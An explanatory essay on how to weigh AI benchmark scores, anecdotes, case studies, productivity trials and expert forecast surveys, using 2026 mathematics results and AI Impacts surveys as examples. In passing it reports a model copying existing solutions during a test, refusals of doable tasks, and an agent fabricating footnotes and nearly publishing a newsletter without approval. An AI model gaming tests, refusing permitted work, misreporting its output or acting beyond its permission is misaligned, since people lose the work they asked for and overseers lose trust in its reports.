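OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, such as filling in an expense claim from a messy collection of receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The benchmark's developers, XLANG Lab and its collaborators, report two scores in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). One counts only tasks the agent completed perfectly, and the other gives partial credit for checkpoints, which average about 27 per task.

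| Model | Completed perfectly | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Headlines could therefore accurately describe the same run by Opus 4.8 as failing four tasks in five or as doing more than half the work. The choice of score also affects which model looks better. Opus 4.7 completed more tasks perfectly than GPT-5.5 but scored very slightly lower on partial credit. This is because GPT-5.5 got a bit further on the tasks it didn't complete perfectly, earning an average of 42% of the credit on them, compared with 38% for Opus 4.7 on its own incomplete tasks.

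*Qwen-CUA* (2026), a paper by the model's developers, reports that Qwen-CUA-Max scored 21.2% on perfect completions and 53.3% on partial credit. It leads Opus 4.8 on the first measure and trails it on the second. But the lead of 0.6 percentage points is less than one task out of 108, so it is no reason to call either model better.

Results from different teams may not be comparable. For instance, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets its agents type system commands as well as use the mouse and keyboard, whereas the main official results typically come from agents that work only through the screen. It also uses a different model to judge the work and to play the user who answers the agent's questions.

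Partial credit is useful when a person will finish the job, but only if the credit for each checkpoint reflects the work it saves. Otherwise, an agent can score well by passing every easy checkpoint and leaving the one that takes an hour.

### Which people, and under what conditions?

Whether a score is "above human level" depends on which humans it is compared with. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed had a human baseline, and the details of a baseline can change the result as much as the harness can.

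ARC Prize tested ARC-AGI-3 on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. It says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48%. Many readers will mistake the 100% for an ordinary person's score. Sol's score of 38.3% looks very poor against that figure, but it is fairly close to the testers' estimated average.

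The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so anyone who gave up doesn't count. If five people try a level, two give up, and the others finish in 20, 30 and 60 actions, the baseline is 30, which only two of the five achieved. This sets the human standard above typical performance.

Other choices probably made people look worse. ARC Prize paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. The bonus gave them a reason to finish games but not to use few actions, which is what the score rewards. They attempted about nine games per session, which left about ten minutes for each. They also had no scratch pad, while a model can use its written reasoning in much the same way.

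With the memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. People might have done better with paper, more time and a bonus for efficiency, but they would have had to improve a lot to close that gap. In another test, Astra could write and run its own programs. ARC Prize is more cautious about those results and treats them as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people had no similar tools.

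The choice of people to compare models with matters just as much for professional work. GDPval used very experienced professionals, but an employer would want to compare models with whoever would otherwise do the job, given their usual software and time.

### Signs and checks

| Distortion | Effect on the score | Visible sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Too high | The model recites a task or meets a requirement nobody stated | Use fresh tasks of equal difficulty, or harmless alterations |
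| Copying during the test | Too high | Logs show the model opening the existing solution | Block access and rerun |
| Tuning to the test | Too high | Scores rise on one benchmark but not on similar ones | Test the same ability in another format |
| Selective reporting | Too high | The developer tried many versions and published one | Publish every result and retest the winner |
| Weak construct validity | Either | Rankings match tests of a different ability | Compare with real work and with other tests of the same ability |
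| Lax automatic scoring | Too high | Reviewers reject work that passed | Have experts review passing work, with human work mixed in |
| Wrong answers or strict tests | Usually too low | Strong models all fail the same items | Have experts review the items, including a sample that models pass |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | The score jumps when the settings change | Rerun with the developer's recommended settings |
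| Tight budget | Too low | The score is still rising at the limit | Raise the limit until the score levels off |
| Refusals | Too low as a measure of ability | The model declines tasks it seems able to do | Count refusals separately |
| Saturation | Hides differences and progress | Scores bunch near the top | Use harder tasks and estimate the practical maximum |
| Adversarial filtering | Too low for the models used as filters | First scores are close to zero | Rerun those models and test them on unfiltered items |
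| All-or-nothing scoring | Hides unfinished work | Perfect completions are far below partial credit | Publish both scores |
| Partial credit | Can hide the lack of finished work | High average score, few finished tasks | Publish both scores and weight checkpoints by the work they save |
| Unsuitable human baseline | Makes the model look better or worse next to people | No details of who took part, their pay, time or tools | Test the people who would do the job, under normal working conditions |

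## What can anecdotes, case studies and personal experience show?

Unlike benchmark scores, most anecdotes don't come with the number of tasks the system attempted, so a reader can't tell whether a brilliant proof or an absurd mistake was typical or a rare result that somebody thought worth sharing.

### The missing denominator

A system with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts, by the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It will succeed four times on average, and anyone who publishes only the successes will have impressive anecdotes about a system that fails 98% of the time.

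The same arithmetic explains why there are embarrassing stories about reliable systems. A system that succeeds 98% of the time has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 200 attempts. If a million people a day each ask a chatbot one question and it answers 99.9% of them correctly, it will still make about a thousand mistakes a day that they could share.

The strength of a success as evidence also depends on the number of attempts. If somebody names a problem in advance and the system gets one try, a success is 25 times as likely from a system with a 50% success rate as from one with a 2% rate. If 200 people try and the public hears only about the best result, a success is almost certain from either system, so hearing about one hardly helps to tell the systems apart.

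Mathematics is a good field for studying this, because people can check proofs and AI companies announced a great many in 2026. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that "successes are announced and failures are not". He adds that announcements often omit the number of attempts, the computing power, the human help and how much of the answer was already in print. In April he had described AI's results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

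Tao rewrites the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template: some tools, at some expense and with some supervision, can do some tasks with some success rate. A typical announcement specifies the task but omits most of the other details. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on long-standing problems. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that there was no information about how many problems the model had tried without success.

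### Sixty-eight open problems

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator" and try to supply the denominator. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 that were still open, he chose 68 that he thought especially interesting and difficult. A human who solved any of them could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal.

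Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access. It had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and other people were working on the same problems:

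| Attempts counted | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt per problem, $300 limit | 2 of 68 |
| GPT-6 Astra, all of Epoch's attempts | 5 of 68 |
| Anyone's, with or without AI, by 29 October 2026 | 17 of 68 |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which credits many of the solutions to a large release by OpenAI in October. All three counts are accurate, so someone could make AI look weak or strong by choosing which one to cite. Only the first measures how often a stated system succeeds under stated conditions.

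An anecdote about cost can also mislead by leaving out the failed attempts. Astra's cheapest solution settled an important open problem for $47, but the benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each problem solved. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, which is more than $44,000 for each of the five.

Even the score of two depends on the spending limit. Epoch's software calculated Astra's costs using an older model's prices, about half the real ones, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to over $500. During the run Astra also disproved a third problem, for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom rightly left it out because it was over the limit, but with a limit of $500 the score would have been three.

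The repeated attempts also show that the assumption of independence can fail badly. Among the problems that Astra tried more than once, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. Those successes came from only five problems, when about a dozen would be expected if every attempt had the same 7% chance. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, while all 172 attempts at 56 other problems failed. More tries at the same problem may therefore add much less than the formula implies, because a system seems able to solve only some of the problems, however often it tries.

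A score of 3% probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then run out of money translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines of code in Lean. The Lean version was so long mainly because nobody had yet formalised one of the results it relied on.

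Other counts differ because they are based on different problems and definitions of success. Tao reports that at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems in the second round of First Proof. Mathematicians had already solved those problems but hadn't published the answers, and expert referees graded ordinary written proofs. An earlier search over 353 formal statements of Erdős problems resolved nine of them. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the nine statements came from seven problems, and that the search unambiguously settled only four of those problems. Some of the other results covered only parts or variants of a problem.

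### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October release consisted of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. This time the company disclosed how many problems it had given the model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that there were roughly 4,000, and that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough.

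Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9%, but that isn't the success rate, because a family isn't the same thing as a solved problem and some of the manuscripts claim only partial solutions. The true rate could be higher if OpenAI left out correct answers to dull questions, or lower if many of the published proofs are wrong.

The rate also depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Other people could then see whether the unsolved problems were harder than the solved ones, and try them on the next model. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had come up with some of the problems itself, because they were so specific. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this.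 If the model did set some of its own problems, it may have favoured ones it could solve.

OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If the unsuccessful attempts took just as much, the whole exercise used the equivalent of about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each family of results.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. Infobae says outside experts spotted the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

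We can't treat three out of 722 (0.4%) as the error rate, because nobody has said how many of the manuscripts had been checked carefully by then. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs to contain errors that may be serious.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A Lean proof is strong evidence that the formal statement is true, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the paper's. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports a mismatch in OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably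 contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

Only human readers can check the results that have no Lean version, and some have given up. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. The proof may still be right, but it should count as unconfirmed until someone can follow it or a computer can check it.

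Outsiders had even less evidence for judging OpenAI's claim to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, makes mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private for about a month while the claim circulated. After the manuscript's release, a critic argued in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee had mainly checked whether the Lean version agreed with the written claims. The critic also disputes that the work solves half of the prize problem on Yang–Mills theory.

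### Who did the work?

Even when a result is correct, it may be unclear how much of it the AI contributed. Readers need to know who chose the task, who intervened and who checked the outcome.

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom, whose website lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding real solutions in other people's papers that he had missed.

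The dispute over an enzyme discovery in September 2026 is harder to settle. Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then asked in a headline whether the AI had made the discovery on its own. A research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may still have contributed something important, but the case is much weaker evidence that AI can find a promising question and answer it without experts. A complete, dated record of the conversations would show what the group supplied. Rerunning the model without the group's findings would be an even better test, provided they weren't in its training data.

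The Navier–Stokes proof led to a similar dispute. Information Age reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Whether the accusation is true affects any estimate of what the model could do on a problem where nobody had made such progress, but not whether the proof is correct.

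People who retell a result can also leave out help that the company has disclosed. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the 722 manuscripts came from one fixed procedure. The exceptions included two of the most newsworthy results, on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, and people edited the zeta paper to make it more readable. The results most likely to appear in anecdotes are therefore poor evidence of what the standard procedure can do.

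Sometimes most of the help an AI gets comes from the task itself. One example is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anyone who ports a program starts with a complete working version, which shows most of what the new code should do. Existing tests can also catch many of the mistakes. A successful port by AI would be good evidence that it can translate a large program under these conditions, but weaker evidence that it could design one. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, so the people directing the work probably knew both the code and the AI tools unusually well. Before expecting the same result, another company would want to know how often those people had to step in.

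### What a good case study adds

Researchers who plan a case study can record all this as they go. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run, using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers, gave a similar result.

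The questions came from unpublished work, so the agents were unlikely to have memorised the answers. The authors knew the subject well enough to notice when a result only looked respectable, though they may also have preferred their own approach. A pass-or-fail benchmark would record zero out of two and miss the most interesting finding, that the agents could build and run the experiments but didn't produce research the authors would accept. However, two cases are almost useless for estimating how often agents fail, because by the formula for repeated failures, two failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%.

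Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) is a more personal example. In February 2026 a member of Epoch's staff spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three pieces of real work, trying to get an AI agent to do it. All three attempts failed, and successors have since replaced the models, but the failures were very different:

- **Rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model.** Claude Code made a site that worked and looked good, but many of its predictions were far from those of the real model. Someone who judged it by appearance would probably have reported a success.
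- **Writing an article from supplied data.** Claude Opus 4.5 received about forty comments over two rounds. The result still had so many small faults that the author preferred to start again. Weak data analysis and graphs held it back more than its prose did.
- **Copying a finished article into a newsletter.** ChatGPT Atlas moved the main text and then made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the post to more than ten thousand subscribers.

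These details could help a developer decide what to fix and an employer decide what to check. But the author deliberately chose hard tasks and judged the results alone, and says that someone better at using AI might have got better results. The marking schemes that Hong and colleagues used for Epoch's work in October make it easier to compare one model with the next.

One well-documented success can show that something is possible. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats AI's results in mathematics as "an existence proof" that AI can contribute to important research. Astra's first solution would have refuted the claim that a language model could never settle an open problem worthy of a high-level journal, even if Astra had failed the other 67 problems. Similarly, one documented failure can show that success isn't guaranteed, which is useful to know before allowing an agent to publish.

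A single case can't show how often something happens, and two cases are weak evidence of a trend. Astra proved one of Bloom's problems in one of three attempts. An equally good successor given one attempt at that problem would have about a two in three chance of failing. If it did fail, someone comparing that failure with Astra's success might wrongly conclude that AI had got worse.

### Experience against the stopwatch

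People who use AI every day have seen many cases, so their impressions should be better evidence than a single anecdote. METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

| Source of the figure | Effect of allowing AI on the time taken |
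|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measurement | 19% more |

On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, this is like expecting to finish in 76 minutes, taking 119, and believing afterwards that it took 80. The 95% range for the slowdown is roughly 2% to 39%, and the developers' estimate of a speedup is well outside it. Weeks of experience had hardly changed that estimate. The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show how current tools affect speed.

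METR's follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), instead estimated that developers returning from the original study took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. For both groups, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a sizeable time saving to a 9% slowdown.

METR doubted these figures because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger than the estimates.

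Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of a randomised trial, even a perfectly run trial will find no saving, because randomisation ensures a fair comparison only among the tasks that people submit.

People misjudge how much time a chatbot saves, even on tasks that take a minute or two. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with 2,691 people in total, using tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, while other people did them. The predicted saving was 55.7 seconds, but the actual saving was only 7.5 seconds, which could have been due to chance.

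On the easier versions, people took ten seconds longer with AI. Any current model can add 27 and 56, so the chatbot's ability wasn't what slowed them down. Across all the tasks, people spent an average of 49 seconds writing the prompt and another 38 dealing with the response. These results don't apply to a job that would take a person all afternoon, where a minute of typing hardly matters.

The participants were good at predicting how long the tasks would take them without AI, and their errors were mainly in predicting how long they would take with it. They felt that the tasks took less effort with AI, though the difference was smaller than they had predicted. If people judge how long a job took partly by how hard it felt, this lower effort may also help explain the developers' mistake.

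Using AI didn't correct the error. In the last experiment, Yu and colleagues assigned people two tasks with or without AI, then let them choose whether to use it on two easy ones. Those who had just used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who hadn't. The AI users were also less inclined to agree that the easy tasks would be quicker to do alone. Perhaps this is because they had never seen how long the first two tasks would have taken them without AI.

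## How much are surveys of experts worth?

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson began asking AI researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in the past 20 years. Their answers also depended on impressions from experience. Hanson had been an AI researcher himself, and his *AI Progress Estimate* (2012) gives his own guess of 5–10% for work on reasoning with probabilities. A few others with 20 years in that field roughly agreed, and like him they had noticed no acceleration. He kept asking until 2017 and collected about 15 answers.

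### From 5% to four centuries

If a subfield covers a share *f* of the distance in 20 years and never changes speed, the years still to go are:

20/*f* − 20

An answer of 5% implies 380 more years, and 10% implies 180. Hanson concluded that at current rates AI would probably take at least another century, and maybe a great many centuries.

The result depends heavily on the expert's answer. Claire Cardie's 20% for language processing implies 80 more years, while Wendy Hall's "less than 1%" for computer-assisted training implies more than 1,980. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* repeats the calculation for the answers Hanson collected and gives a median of 372 years from 2020.

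The weakest part of the calculation is the constant speed. The table shows what happens if progress instead doubles in speed every ten years, both before and after the question:

| Distance covered in the past 20 years | Years to go at constant speed | Years to go if speed doubles every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 62 |
| 5% | 380 | 39 |
| 10% | 180 | 30 |
| 20% | 80 | 20 |

Hanson did say "at current rates", and only four of the nine people who commented on speed had seen any acceleration. But acceleration of this kind is easy to miss early on. A researcher whose field had covered 5% would have seen progress of about 1.7 percentage points in the first decade and 3.3 in the second, and would have had to compare the two decades from memory.

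The calculation also assumes that each subfield advances independently of the others. Melanie Mitchell's estimate for her own field, analogical reasoning, was 5%. Language models later did well on some of the field's letter puzzles, though nobody had built them for that purpose, and Mitchell disputes that they can reason by analogy in general. Nobody knows how many subfields have to reach human level before AI as a whole does, but AI Impacts assumed it would happen when the median subfield did.

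A larger survey in 2016 included nearly the same question, and the same arithmetic gave a median of 36 years from 2020, a tenth of Hanson's figure. Experience seems to explain part of the gap. Answers from people with less than ten years in their field implied 24 years, while answers from the only eight people with at least 20 years implied 142. Newcomers may have seen only the recent period of fast progress, or they may overrate what they have seen.

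### Four surveys of AI researchers

That 2016 survey was the first of four by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first edition of the survey, which went to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The 2023 edition, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered six publication venues. AI Impacts published the newest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026),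 a Hungarian news report on it by Portfolio, says that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of automating every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
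| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2023, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. People often call the resulting dates medians, but they aren't the middle of the respondents' individual dates. If half the researchers were sure of 2030 and the other half sure of 2100, the average would stay at 50% for the 70 years in between, even though nobody expected anything to happen in those years.

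The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys, so the researchers had good reason to reconsider. Yet their expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year, and the dates for 11 of those tasks moved later. Perhaps the new systems changed their view of general progress more than their view of particular tasks. Answers to a vague question about the distant future may also swing more because respondents have less to check them against.

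Expert forecasts can also move later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which compares a 2019 survey with the 2016 one, reports that the date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. A forecaster who learned nothing new should move the date slightly later each year, because the early years in their forecast have passed without the event. The shifts to earlier dates after 2022 therefore suggest that events surprised many researchers.

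### Every task or every occupation

The forecast date in the 2023 survey was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for automating every occupation. This is odd because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. Nobody has explained the 69-year gap, and all four surveys have had a gap of more than 50 years.

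Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular surgeon may remind people of difficulties they may not think of when asked about "every task". Some may also have pictured employers replacing their staff, despite being told not to.

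Experts' answers also depend on whether they are asked for a year or a probability. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The others gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away (2040) for those who gave years and 34 years away (2057) for those who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The headline date of 2047 therefore depends partly on that choice of weights.

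Wording matters less when comparing surveys that asked the same questions in the same proportions. Even the wording that produced longer estimates gave 34 years in 2023, down from 37 years for both wordings combined in 2022. The evidence that forecasts moved earlier is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular date.

### A stricter definition and a condition

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel that, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), includes computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys the general public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier forecasts.

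In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel when AGI would arrive. The definition was demanding, since the AI had to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AGI would count as having arrived if most of the panelists agreed that it had. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%.

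People can easily quote 2050 and forget the condition. If one person held both median views, their chance of AGI by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%. That chance would reach 50% only some years later, once the conditional probability had risen to 62.5%.

The panel's result is also hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts surveys. The AI Impacts definition includes physical work as well, which should make the date later, yet researchers in December 2024 gave 2042. Because the panel includes people outside AI research and the questions differ in other ways, we can't tell from the two dates whether expert opinion changed between 2024 and 2026.

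In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers using a much looser definition, a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 23 of them (22.3%) thought such a system already existed and another 24.3% expected one within two years. With so few people, the 22.3% could easily be off by eight points even if they were a random sample of researchers, but no plausible error would reconcile it with a date of 2050.

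### The argument over the slow scenario

The institute has also had trouble with wording. In 2025 it described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid. Under slow progress, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and book a week's family holiday as well as a good travel agent. Robots could load a dishwasher in some modern homes.

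*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, objects that the survey's "slow" scenario already involves a great deal of progress, which left no suitable option for a panelist who expected AI to stagnate. It adds that calling such a world "slow" might raise everyone's idea of normal progress. In support, the post cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where people expected household robots like those in the scenario only in mid-2032.

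An author of the institute's report replied that the panelists had to choose the scenario that *best matched* events, so "slow" included anything slower. Other questions covered a wider range, and some people had complained of the opposite problem, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Those complaints are a fair defence against the charge of optimism, but they also show that the panelists disagreed about what AI could do in 2025, so their answers mix views about the present with views about the future. Whether the word "slow" influenced the answers remains untested, and measuring that would require a second version of the question with different scenarios.

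Another criticism led the institute to change its wording in December 2025. It had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, and then reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. Suppose one expert is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and another sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both might answer 23%, but the first thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". The institute's report now gives the figure as an expected share of panelists.

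### How earlier forecasts turned out

The institute has also checked some of its forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, were also too low. Experts gave a 21.4% chance that models would do as well as they did, and superforecasters gave 9.3%.

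An event with an 8.6% chance happens about one time in twelve, so a single surprise would prove little. Progress on two more benchmarks in the tournament also exceeded what most participants expected, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. But all four results came from the same few years of rapid progress in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be.

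AI researchers also underestimated progress in mathematics. In 2023 they gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals by 2045, and a 50% chance of solving long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. By October 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved several of Bloom's Erdős problems, and OpenAI had claimed a solution to Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

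The researchers have instead been too optimistic about physical tasks. In 2016 they thought a robot would probably fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee within about six years, but in 2022 robots were still far slower. Herbert Simon was much more overoptimistic when he forecast that machines would do all human work by 1985, though that was one man's opinion and not a survey result.

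A fair score would need to cover every forecast, because the researchers look too cautious if judged only on theorems and too optimistic if judged only on laundry. The 2016 respondents gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance each of arriving within ten years. If those forecasts were well calibrated, at least ten of the 20 should have arrived by 2026, and probably more, since some had much earlier dates. Checking this would require judging all 20 against their original descriptions.

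Accuracy on short-term forecasts may not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group's forecasts for 2025 were very slightly more accurate, but the difference could be chance. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores will mean for the economy.

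Which group is more optimistic also varies. Superforecasters were more doubtful than experts about the Olympiad in 2022, but more optimistic in the 2026 survey about software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster thought a model would probably complete 80% of these tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. It would be rash to adjust either group's forecasts by assuming it will always err in the same direction.

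### Whose opinion is it?

An early survey shows how much the choice of experts matters. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reissues a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom first published in 2014. People from conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median date of 2040 for high-level machine intelligence, while a group of the most-cited AI researchers gave 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) offers a likely reason: people who choose to work on general intelligence may be predisposed to expect it early.

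The largest differences of opinion today are between people inside and outside the leading AI companies. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff think AI could by then handle at least four-fifths of their current work, while only 5% of American workers expect that of their own jobs.

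The staff may well know something that outsiders don't, since they can use models before release and much of their work is programming, which AI does unusually well. They also chose to join an AI company and stand to gain if it succeeds. A survey can't separate these explanations. Academics have interests too, and a professor whose methods have gone out of fashion may be slow to credit the ones that replaced them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a similar divide among 25 leading researchers interviewed in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth from AI that improves itself.

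Company researchers are probably underrepresented in the newest AI Impacts survey. It invited people who had published in certain venues, and Portfolio notes that the leading companies now publish less there. If the people who have seen the newest models expect faster progress, having too few of them in the survey will make the average predicted date later.

### Who replies, and when

Most of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply, and their views could differ from those of the people who did. If 15% of invitees reply and 60% of those agree with a statement, the share of all invitees who agree could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the others agree, to 94%, if all of them do. At a given response rate, more replies don't narrow this range, so the survey's 2,778 replies don't rule out a bias from who chose to answer.

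A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raised this objection, and suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI's risks hadn't opened the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives a fairly strong reply:

- The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50 whatever their views.
- About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people left when the questions turned to risk.
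- People who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else.

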